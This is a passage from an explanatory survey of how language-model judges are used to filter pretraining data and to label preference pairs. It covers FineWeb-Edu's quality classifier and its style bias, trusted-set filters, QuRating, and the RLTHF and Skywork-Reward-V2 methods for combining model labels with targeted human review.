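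Penedo and colleagues tried several prompts and found that this additive form worked best. They specified school level to keep the judge from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers.

The quality classifier predicts the judge's score in two steps. An existing model converts a page into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a linear regression computes a weighted sum of those numbers. Penedo and colleagues trained only the regression, using 410,000 of the scored pages and keeping the other 50,000 for testing. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

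They rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and kept every page that scored at least 3. They chose this threshold after comparing how several thresholds affected trained models. It gave the best balance between performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and performance on others such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

To measure the benefit, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each set. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, was 33% with FineWeb and 37% with FineWeb-Edu. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin over chance grew by half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next best open data set needed 300 billion.

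The filter changed the subject matter too. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting ordinary web pages and social media. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, so they favour models that are better at reference and academic text.

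### Errors in the judge and errors in its imitation

A page can get the wrong score because the judge misjudges pages of that kind, or because the classifier fails to predict what the judge would have given it. The second kind of error is easy to measure, since it needs only the judge's own scores. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the page where the company behind FineWeb publishes the model, compares the two on 46,867 pages that the classifier had not seen in training. At the threshold of 3, the counts are:

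| | Judge gives 3 or more | Judge gives 2 or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier keeps | 2,679 | 834 | 3,513 |
| Classifier rejects | 1,660 | 41,694 | 43,354 |
| Total | 4,339 | 42,528 | 46,867 |

The classifier and the judge agree on whether to keep a page 94.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. But the classifier keeps only 62% of the pages the judge would keep, and 24% of the pages it keeps are ones the judge would reject. Most of these wrongly kept pages were close to passing, since the judge gave 764 of the 834 a score of 2. The classifier also gives fewer high scores. The judge gave 125 pages a 5 and the classifier gave only three, because a regression model's predictions fall close to the average when they are uncertain.

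Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% at this threshold. F1 combines precision, the share of kept pages that belong in the set, with recall, the share of pages belonging in the set that the filter keeps. For the kept pages in the table, it is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.763 × 0.617 / (0.763 + 0.617) ≈ 0.68

The reported 82% is probably an average of this figure and the F1 for rejected pages, 0.97. A high F1 for rejected pages is easy to get when nine in ten pages should be rejected, so 82% makes the kept set look cleaner than it is.

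All these figures are calculated as if the judge were correct. A classifier that reproduced Llama's scores perfectly would also reproduce Llama's mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires either human labels or an experiment that changes a page in a known way.

### Web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep all the facts, names and dates, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. A score that measured only content should hardly change after this rewriting.

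They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with two that the chip company Nvidia had made, which imitate different judges:

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected documents that pass at 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

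The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its results section gives 6%. The 7% figure is for the Mixtral version, so it probably appears in the abstract by mistake, and 6% is the better number.

Six per cent of the rejected pages is a large number relative to the pages kept. In Hugging Face's sample, the classifier kept 7.5% of pages. If a change of style let 6% of the remaining 92.5% pass too, the kept set would grow to about 13% of all pages, and over two fifths of it would have got in because of that change. Nobody has rewritten the whole web in this way, so we can't infer how much of the real FineWeb-Edu was kept because of its style. But the calculation does show that many pages are close enough to the threshold for style to determine whether they pass.

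At a threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten documents, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz count as the worst result of the three. This figure is harder to interpret because the classifier also gives about 1% of ordinary pages a 4 or higher, and it is unclear how many of the rewritten documents scored below 4 before they were rewritten.

One example is a customer's review of a tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version adds a heading and replaces "I" with "a user", but keeps the same remarks about steeping times and sweetness. The review's score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so it would enter the educational data set. A blogger's invitation to reply in haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79 and would still be excluded. A lesson on binary code, which was already educational, stayed at about 4.2.

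A larger judge did not remove the effect. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron version on the same pages as FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but with scores from a 340-billion-parameter model. But all three classifiers share one embedding model, so the weakness might come from that model rather than from the judges. The embedding model also reads at most 512 tokens, so a long page may pass just because its opening is tidy. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen rewrite the pages only in Wikipedia's style, so the classifiers may be responding to tidier text in general, or to features of machine-written prose, more than to Wikipedia's format.

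They repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas. The rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of them scored above the median original. The originals' scores also differed between areas, with science among the highest, so a single threshold for the whole web favours some subjects over others.

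### Human scores for the same prompt

To find out whether the judge was at fault, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three human annotators score each of 100 documents using the judge's prompt. The human scores were on average 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the original judge. The researchers conclude that much of the classifiers' weakness comes from the judge. The result supports that, but 0.77 is not the judge's average error on web pages.

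One reason is that they chose the documents whose classifier score had changed most after rewriting, where a mistake is most likely. They also spread the sample evenly over the judge's scores, which gives an average of about 2.5. The average in Hugging Face's sample was 1.3, because the judge gives most web pages a 0 or a 1. High scores are more likely than low ones to contain an upward error, so even a judge with no overall bias would seem to score too high on a sample with so many of them. If the annotators' scores rose by only half a point for each point on the judge's scale, this effect alone would produce a gap of about 0.6.

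The three annotators were master's students on a language-processing course, and teachers might have interpreted the criteria differently. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz do not report how closely the annotators agreed with one another.

### Filters that learn from a trusted set

FineWeb-Edu does improve benchmark scores, so a filter with a style bias can evidently still help. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, examines why such filters work. It looks at a classifier that learns to tell a small trusted set, such as curated instruction data, from ordinary web text, rather than to imitate a language model's scores. A page's score is the estimated probability that it comes from the trusted set, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring share of pages. The makers of DCLM, another large web data set,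 used this kind of filter. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares multilingual versions of the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and finds that models trained on the data they select are about equally good.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested developers' common assumption that such a filter finds web pages that resemble the trusted set. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. As the selections became stricter, accuracy on the easier ARC questions mostly rose, but the models got better at predicting the trusted set only at first, and then got worse. With two of the trusted sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

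The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. If it is as accurate as possible, a page's score is

score = p_trusted / (p_trusted + p_web)

where the two terms are how common that kind of page is in the trusted set and on the web. A kind that makes up 10% of both scores 0.5. One that makes up 2% of the trusted set but only 0.1% of the web scores 0.95, so the filter prefers it even though it is five times rarer in the trusted set. Being unlike ordinary web text counts as much as being like the trusted set.

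Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text. They split one trusted set into ten parts by score and found that stricter filtering made models better at predicting the top part and much worse at predicting the bottom part, which looked most like the ordinary web. The top part was also closest to the benchmark questions. They then tried a method that does match the trusted set, here the instruction dataset OpenOrca. The resulting models predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the benchmark.

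They also present evidence that filtered data can beat the trusted set itself, but it is less convincing. They used the 20% of web text that scored highest against OpenOrca as a new trusted set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on the top 1% from a second round of filtering reached 53.8%. Because the new trusted set was also filtered web text, the result may only mean that stricter filtering works better than looser filtering.

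FineWeb-Edu's classifier has no trusted set, so the argument about ratios does not apply to it directly. But here too, a benchmark gain doesn't prove that the filter selects for educational value. Much of FineWeb-Edu's success could come from removing advertisements and lists of keywords, and little from how well it ranks the remaining pages.

### How much the style bias matters

A defender of FineWeb-Edu could argue that the bias doesn't matter as long as the trained models are better. The prompt also asks for coherence and clear writing, so part of a tidier page's higher score is justified. Some evidence suggests that tidying text makes it more useful for training. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) took German pages that scored between 1.5 and 2 on a similar scale and had a model rewrite them as textbook passages, children's textbooks or blog posts. A model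 trained only on the rewritten pages did as well as models trained on pages that originally scored at least 2 or 3.

However, those pages were already close to the threshold, and the rewriting also shortened them by about 13%, probably by dropping repetitive and uninformative passages. The result doesn't show whether a tea review that started at 0.52 is worth training on. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on the text that passed the filter after their rewriting, so nobody knows whether it would help or harm.

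The defence fails when someone is trying to get a page through the filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could publish propaganda in a style that passes. A small amount of it would hardly change an average benchmark score, and a prompt that doesn't list correctness as a criterion gives the judge little basis for rejecting it.

The defence also depends on what the model is for. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained French medical models for tasks such as finding disease names in text. The model trained on unfiltered medical web pages scored 45 on a combined scale from 0 to 100. The score was 59 when they kept only pages with high educational value, by a rubric adapted to medicine, 78 when they kept only pages in which medical terms made up at least a tenth of the characters, and 81 when they applied both filters. The standard errors run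 from 4 to 15 points, so the small differences mean little, but filtering by medical terms clearly beat using no filter.

### Scores from pairwise judgements

If educational filters worked only through style, selecting for style directly should work just as well. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested four criteria separately: writing style, facts and trivia, required expertise, and educational value. They used pairwise judgements because they expected them to be more reliable than pointwise scores. In a small trial, they ranked ten documents by writing style and had GPT-3.5 judge the same documents using both methods. Its pairwise judgements matched their order on about 40 of the 45 pairs, and its pointwise scores on about 36.

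GPT-3.5 then compared 250,000 pairs of excerpts on each criterion, in both orders to cancel out position bias. To turn these judgements into one number per document, Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the two documents' ratings. Equal ratings give each document a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-rated document a 73% chance. A small model was trained to rate one document at a time, so that the differences between its ratings predict the judge's choices. It predicted over 93% of new choices correctly. Like FineWeb-Edu's classifier, it can score a whole corpus without the judge.

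Wettig and colleagues selected 30 billion tokens out of 260 billion and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. Taking only the highest-rated documents worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. They got better results by sampling documents at random, with higher-rated ones more likely to be drawn. A document rated two points above another was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The model trained on text sampled for educational value beat one trained on randomly chosen text on all ten tasks, by 1.8% on average, about the same benefit as training for 50% more steps. The model trained on text sampled for writing style was the best at predicting new text but improved little on the tasks. Style therefore can't be the whole reason educational filters work, at least not the polished, literary style that the style prompt described.

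*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to pages that had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter. GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of pages on six criteria, including factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. A small model trained on these comparisons agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7% of new pairs. As with FineWeb-Edu, this figure measures only how well the small model imitates the judge, so it does not show that the judge can recognise a factual error.

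None of the six ratings had a correlation above 0.33 with the FineWeb-Edu score. The correlations may be much higher on ordinary web pages, because correlations shrink when every page has already passed one of the filters.

Garrod and colleagues kept the pages that scored above the median on accuracy, engagement and structure, which left 16% of them. A model trained on these pages averaged 39.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for one trained on unselected FineWeb-Edu. A version they produced by mistake, with a stricter threshold for structure and looser ones for accuracy and engagement, reached 39.6%. They trained each model only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The version with the looser accuracy threshold also did better, so it is hard to credit the accuracy ratings for the gain.

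### German web text

The clearest recent test of the original recipe is in German. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, had Llama 3.3 70B score 500,000 German pages for educational value with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and for coherence and information value with a second prompt. They trained a classifier for each of the three scores and applied them all to about 500 million pages. Each model below has 350 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, going through the smaller sets several times:

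| Pages kept | Different tokens available (billions) | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 | 36.5 |
| High information value | 65 | 38.0 |
| High educational value | 33 | 38.6 |
| All three | 28 | 39.2 |

The coherence filter, which ignores whether a page is informative, produced half the gain of the educational filter. This fits the view that much of the benefit comes from removing bad text, although the educational filter was also far stricter. The coherence filter did better than the educational one on a test of predicting the last word of a story passage.

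In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) had objected that filters like FineWeb-Edu's remove about 90% of the data and leave too little for long training runs. In the German experiments, repeating the data made up for this. The set that passed all three filters kept its lead after seven epochs, and the lead was slightly larger with models of 1 billion parameters. Aynetdinov and colleagues did not test larger models or runs beyond 200 billion tokens, so the objection may still hold for frontier models.

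A German set filtered by the company Aleph Alpha scored 33.1, worse than random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that judged its documents. But those documents were much shorter, averaging about 300 tokens compared with almost 800 in the random sample, and the model was trained on them nearly five times, so the judges may not be the cause.

The best threshold also seems to depend on the judge. Gold and colleagues used a Mistral model to score German pages and found that a threshold of 1 did not help, 2 did, and 3 was no better than 2. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) offers a likely reason. Classifiers that imitated different judges ranked pages in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.87, but their average scores differed. Scores were higher for classifiers imitating Gemma than for those imitating Mistral, and lowest for those imitating Llama.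 A 3 from one judge can therefore mean the same as a 2 from another. A developer who changes the judge but copies FineWeb-Edu's threshold may keep a very different share of the web. The developer can avoid this by setting the share of pages to keep instead of a score threshold.

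## Sending only the likely errors to humans: RLTHF

RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), a 2025 method from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a language model to judge which of two responses is better, rather than which examples to keep. The model labels every preference pair, and people review only the labels that are likely to be wrong.

### Preference labels from a model alone

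In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from human annotators' labels. In RLAIF, an AI model provides the labels instead. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) compared the two.

The researchers showed Google's PaLM 2 a prompt and two responses to it, numbered 1 and 2. They read the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token, rather than asking for a written verdict. They did this with the responses in both orders and averaged the results to offset position bias. If a response gets 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, its label is 0.6, and the reward model trains on that fraction rather than on a win-or-loss label.

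On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human label 78% of the time. Humans agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. However, Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs the annotator had been confident about, which are probably easier. On dialogue tasks, the best prompts reached 69% agreement for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

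People then judged the trained policies. They preferred RLAIF's summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF's summaries. When they compared RLAIF and RLHF directly, they split evenly. In a dialogue test, they rated 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's.

A much smaller labeller agreed with humans on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet people preferred the policy trained on its labels to the same baseline 68% of the time, probably because noise in the labels averages out over many pairs. Adding the model's labels to the full set of human ones gave no improvement over human labels alone. RLTHF instead uses a few human labels to correct the model's.

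### How RLTHF chooses which labels to check

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts by having a model such as GPT-4o label the better response in every pair, given a short description of the task and the criteria. A reward model is then trained on those labels with the same Bradley–Terry formula as QuRating, using the two responses' rewards in place of document ratings. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labelled winners more probable. The reward model mostly learns features that many winners share, so it can give the labelled loser the higher reward when a label conflicts with those features. This only works if training stops before the reward model memorises individual labels, so Xu and colleagues use the version that does best on held-out pairs.

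RLTHF next ranks all pairs by the reward gap, which is the labelled winner's reward minus the labelled loser's. Plotted in that order, the gaps form a falling curve with two bends. Above the upper bend, the "elbow", the reward model's scores strongly agree with the labels, and most labels are correct. Below the lower bend, the "knee", many are wrong. A third point, the "reflection point", is at the negative of the elbow's gap, so if the elbow is at 1.5, the reflection point is at −1.5. Below it, the scores conflict with the labels so strongly that RLTHF flips the labels without human review. People label pairs starting from the reflection point.

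Take five pairs, with the elbow at 1.5 and the knee at 0:

| Pair | Labelled winner's reward | Labelled loser's reward | Gap | Probability of the label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.92 | Keep |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.86 | Keep |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | Leave out for now |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.38 | Send to a person |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | −2.4 | 0.08 | Flip |

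Xu and colleagues then train a new reward model on the cleaner set, repeating each human label four times so that the far more numerous model labels don't outweigh it. They start the next cycle by ranking all the pairs again, including those left out. Early rounds exclude much of the uncertain middle of the ranking, and later rounds include more of it. To save effort, they run the cycle on a random quarter of the data and use the final reward model to label the whole set.

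### Accuracy and human effort

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 conversations with two possible replies each, and on TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. With GPT-4o as the labeller, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs (about 9,700). On TL;DR it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% (about 6,500). In both cases, humans labelled roughly a quarter of the pairs in the portion where the cycle ran. Reward models trained on the fully relabelled sets reached 91.8% for HH-RLHF and 89.6% for TL;DR.

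The results by round are for the weaker GPT-4o mini. Each round added human labels for 1% of the full dataset. The "plain" columns show the same process without repeating human labels or excluding uncertain pairs:

| Round | HH-RLHF, full method | HH-RLHF, plain | TL;DR, full method | TL;DR, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| 1 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
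| 3 | 84.7 | 75.3 | 82.5 | 74.9 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.7 |
| 5 | 87.7 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 76.0 |

Without any human labels, accuracy also stayed near 75%, so the reward model could not correct itself. But accuracy in the plain columns is hardly better. Choosing the right pairs for people to label improved accuracy very little until the method also gave those labels more weight and removed doubtful ones.

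With GPT-4o, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label on HH-RLHF as labelling random pairs did, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. As Xu and colleagues describe it, though, the random baseline simply mixed human labels with the model's. Random labels might have done much better with the extra weight and cleaning used in RLTHF, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from targeting likely errors.

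### The comparison with full human labelling

Xu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its responses with those of the same model before preference training, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset. These are the percentages of comparisons each policy won:

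| Training labels | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 49.2 | 59.2 | 56.4 |
| Model plus random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| All "human" labels | 55.7 | 60.2 | 60.2 |

RLTHF beat full human labelling by 2.1 to 2.4 points, but with 4,000 prompts, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about two points. Claude judged the responses, with no human judges. Xu and colleagues chose it over GPT-4 because GPT models had supplied the initial labels. That choice reduces the risk of self-preference, but models from different companies can still share errors.

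The bigger problem is that many of the "human" labels in the experiments had been changed to match a model's predictions. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that it contradicted, 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as ground truth for all experiments. Nobody labelled anything new, so wherever RLTHF called for a human label, the experiments used one from this altered dataset.

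After that step, the "human" choice in the training data is always the response that this reward model prefers. The experiments therefore tested whether one reward model could predict another's preferences, which is probably easier than predicting those of real people, who are less consistent. A developer with human labels for only 6% of the pairs also couldn't clean the data this way, because the cleaning used human labels for every pair.

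Xu and colleagues flipped some of the original labels because mistakes in them tend to fall on the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people, and they expect annotators with fewer pairs to make fewer mistakes. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on the flipped labels also had a higher win rate (55.7%) than the one trained on the originals (51.0%). They attribute RLTHF's lead over full human labelling to its removal of noisy and biased labels, but this is less convincing because a reward model had already cleaned the "human" labels. The experiments show that a few reliable labels can correct many unreliable ones, but how much labelling RLTHF would save with real annotators is still unknown.

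### Errors that become the pattern

RLTHF finds labels that disagree with what the reward model has learned from the other labels. Suppose GPT-4o nearly always labels the reply with a safety warning as the better one, but the developer's users don't want warnings. The reward model will learn to reward warnings, so the mislabeled pairs will have large positive gaps and stay in the data. If GPT-4o labeled one such pair correctly, RLTHF might flip it to the wrong answer.

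*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how reward models learn consistent errors in human labels. Suppose something shifts annotators' preference for one kind of response from 50% to 53%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits the new labels gives that kind of response an advantage of ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12. The advantage is small for any one pair, but the policy can get it every time it produces that kind of response.

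Random errors also make the ranking less useful. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 16% of HH-RLHF's labels halved one reward model's average score gap, while halving a larger model's gap took 33%. GPT-4o's labels were wrong about a quarter of the time, so RLTHF's first curve may already be much flatter than one from clean labels. Reward models trained on noisier labels also produced scores that tracked length more closely, so a noisy first round could flag some pairs just because the labelled winner is short.

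RLTHF's safeguard is to have people check the model's labels on a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the confident region. If they often disagree with the labels, the developer rewrites the labelling instructions. For HH-RLHF, the sample would be at most about 160 pairs, or 40 if it comes only from the quarter of the dataset in use. That is enough to discover that the model has misunderstood the task.

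Checking a sample of the confident labels isn't enough to find a narrow, consistent error. Suppose people normally agree with 90% of these labels, but the model always mislabels one kind of pair that makes up 2% of them. Agreement would fall to about 88%, but a sample of 160 has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Only about three of the affected pairs would appear in that sample, among some 16 ordinary disagreements. With a sample of 40, there is a 45% chance that none would appear.

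Later rounds can correct some consistent errors. If the model prefers warnings only slightly, some of those pairs will have small or negative gaps, and human labels on them will weaken that preference. The rise in accuracy suggests that corrections spread to similar pairs. But average accuracy over a whole dataset can't show whether one kind of error remains, so a developer should sample the confident region separately by topic and features such as length, and repeat the check in later rounds.

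The same weakness affects systems that send answers to human reviewers based on how uncertain a model appears. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this in financial question answering, with people reviewing the 20% of answers that looked least certain. Using signals from the models' outputs, reviewers caught only 7% to 25% of the confident wrong answers, compared with about 20% expected from reviewing the same number at random. Using signals from the models' internal states, they caught 26% to 40%.

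### Other ways to divide the work

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human labels to decide how confident a judge must be before a developer accepts its verdict. The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, each time using a human-labelled sample to calculate an upper limit on how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people. It stops before that limit exceeds the developer's target.

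The judges' own confidence was too high, so Jung and colleagues instead measured confidence by putting several annotators' examples in the judge's prompt, one annotator at a time, and averaging the verdicts. Skywork-Reward-V2 later guided judges with human examples on a much larger scale.

On TL;DR, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement, the method accepted verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 judging every pair never met the target. The guarantee holds only for data like the labelled sample, and because it covers average agreement, a rare kind of error can still go unnoticed. But roughly 280 of the 500 labels would fall among the accepted pairs, so the method tests confident verdicts more thoroughly than RLTHF's check does.

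Sending uncertain cases to people also helps only if people judge those cases better than the model does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. A fact-checking model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one. Overall, the model was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the humans on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure slightly overstates the benefit, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same data.

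Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the evidence the model had found. Showing them its reasoning and verdict led them to copy its mistakes. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the model's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Methods also differ over which pairs people should label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties, which would be pairs 3 and 4 in the earlier example. That suits a developer who is collecting labels from scratch, whereas RLTHF already has a label for each pair and looks for those most worth correcting. But people disagree on some near-ties, and more labels won't settle those. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separated the judge's uncertainty into a part due to such disagreement and a part due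 to the judge's lack of information. On a dataset with 100 human labels per item, sending people the items with the most uncertainty of the second kind removed 83% more error than sending them those with the highest total uncertainty. Simply choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did about as well.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger model instead of a person. This is cheaper, but the stronger model may repeat the first model's errors. *Targeting Misalignment* (2026) asks for more feedback where the reward model and the policy conflict, and reports better results even with a biased reward model. These conflicts could reveal errors the reward model makes confidently, but only if the policy doesn't make them too.

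### Checking the annotators' own effort

RLTHF repeats each human label four times, so a careless label does four times the damage. Careless labels are hard to spot when reasonable people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. It compares two ways to estimate η: having an expert label the same pairs, and giving the annotator some pairs twice.

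Suppose two careful people agree on 60% of pairs, and a careful person repeats their own verdict 95% of the time. An annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs will agree with the expert 59.5% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% will agree 58% of the time. When they judge the same pairs twice, the two annotators match their own earlier verdicts 92.8% and 86% of the time, a much larger difference. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four real datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator, even under ideal conditions.

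As with judges, consistency doesn't rule out bias. An annotator who always chooses the longer response would easily pass a consistency check, and so would one who asks a consistent language model for the answer. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on one platform used a language model in a summarisation task. It proposes a test that compares workers' answers with one another while accounting for the answers a language model would give. Workers' use of language models is a particular problem for RLTHF, because a worker who consults the model that made the original labels will tend to repeat the error they were asked to correct.

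Developers can also weight annotators by estimated reliability to infer the most likely correct labels, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does. Decisions about whom to trust can change the data considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, which changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

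## Guiding LLM judges with human examples: Skywork-Reward-V2

RLTHF uses human labels to correct a model's labels. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from Skywork AI, also uses human-labelled pairs as examples in the judges' prompts, so one human verdict can influence the labels of many similar pairs.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contain a prompt or response written by a language model. Every pair already had a label, but many labels were poor. In an early experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on their initial reward model.

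### Eight rounds with annotators

Stage 1 starts from about 80,000 pairs in an earlier Skywork dataset. For each pair, a language model first writes the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators then decide which response is better. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may consult models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but may not leave the decision to them. When a question has an objective answer, models mark each response as correct or incorrect before the annotator sees it. If an annotator can't tell which response is better, the pair is dropped.

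The human-verified pairs form a "gold" set, and the pairs that LLM judges label form a "silver" set. Each of the eight rounds begins by training a reward model on the silver set and testing it on the gold set. From the two responses' rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability *p* that the labelled winner is better. The pipeline then searches the unverified pool for pairs that resemble the ones the reward model found difficult. For each gold pair, the number it retrieves is

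k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = ⌈8 × (1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the labelled winner's reward is 0.85 higher than the loser's, p is about 0.70 and 8 × 0.30 = 2.4, so the pipeline retrieves three pairs. It retrieves eight when the reward model prefers the wrong response, and only one when p is 0.95.

The search compares the conversations and the written attributes, but not the responses. If the reward model made a mistake because one response was longer, the retrieved pairs will cover similar subjects but may not differ in length in the same way.

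Several LLMs then label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs and their human verdicts in the prompt. Each model judges a pair more than once, and the pipeline combines the verdicts first within each model and then across models. This should reduce the influence of any one model's bias, but if most of the examples favour the same kind of answer, the judges may copy that preference. The new labels join the silver set for the next round, while annotators keep adding to the gold set.

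Stage 1 covers just under a million pairs. Liu and colleagues say people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which suggests the number is nearer 100,000, or 0.4% of the final 26 million pairs. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

### Tens of millions of pairs without annotators

Stage 2 processes the rest of the pool without further human labelling. It leaves a pair unchanged if the best reward model from Stage 1 gives the labelled winner a higher reward by any margin, whereas RLTHF relies only on large reward gaps. The remaining pairs go to the LLM judges, again with human-verified examples in the prompt.

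A consistency check also uses a second, "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair passes if its original label matches the gold model's preference and that of either the LLM judges or the Stage 1 reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without new labelling.

Stage 2 therefore keeps many pairs because their labels match what its own reward model already predicts. How well this works depends on whether the reward model and the original labels are wrong on the same pairs. Suppose 70% of the original labels are correct and the reward model is right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of pairs, and about 90% of those labels are correct. But if the reward model repeats half of the original labels' mistakes, they agree on 80% of pairs, and only about 81% of those labels are correct.

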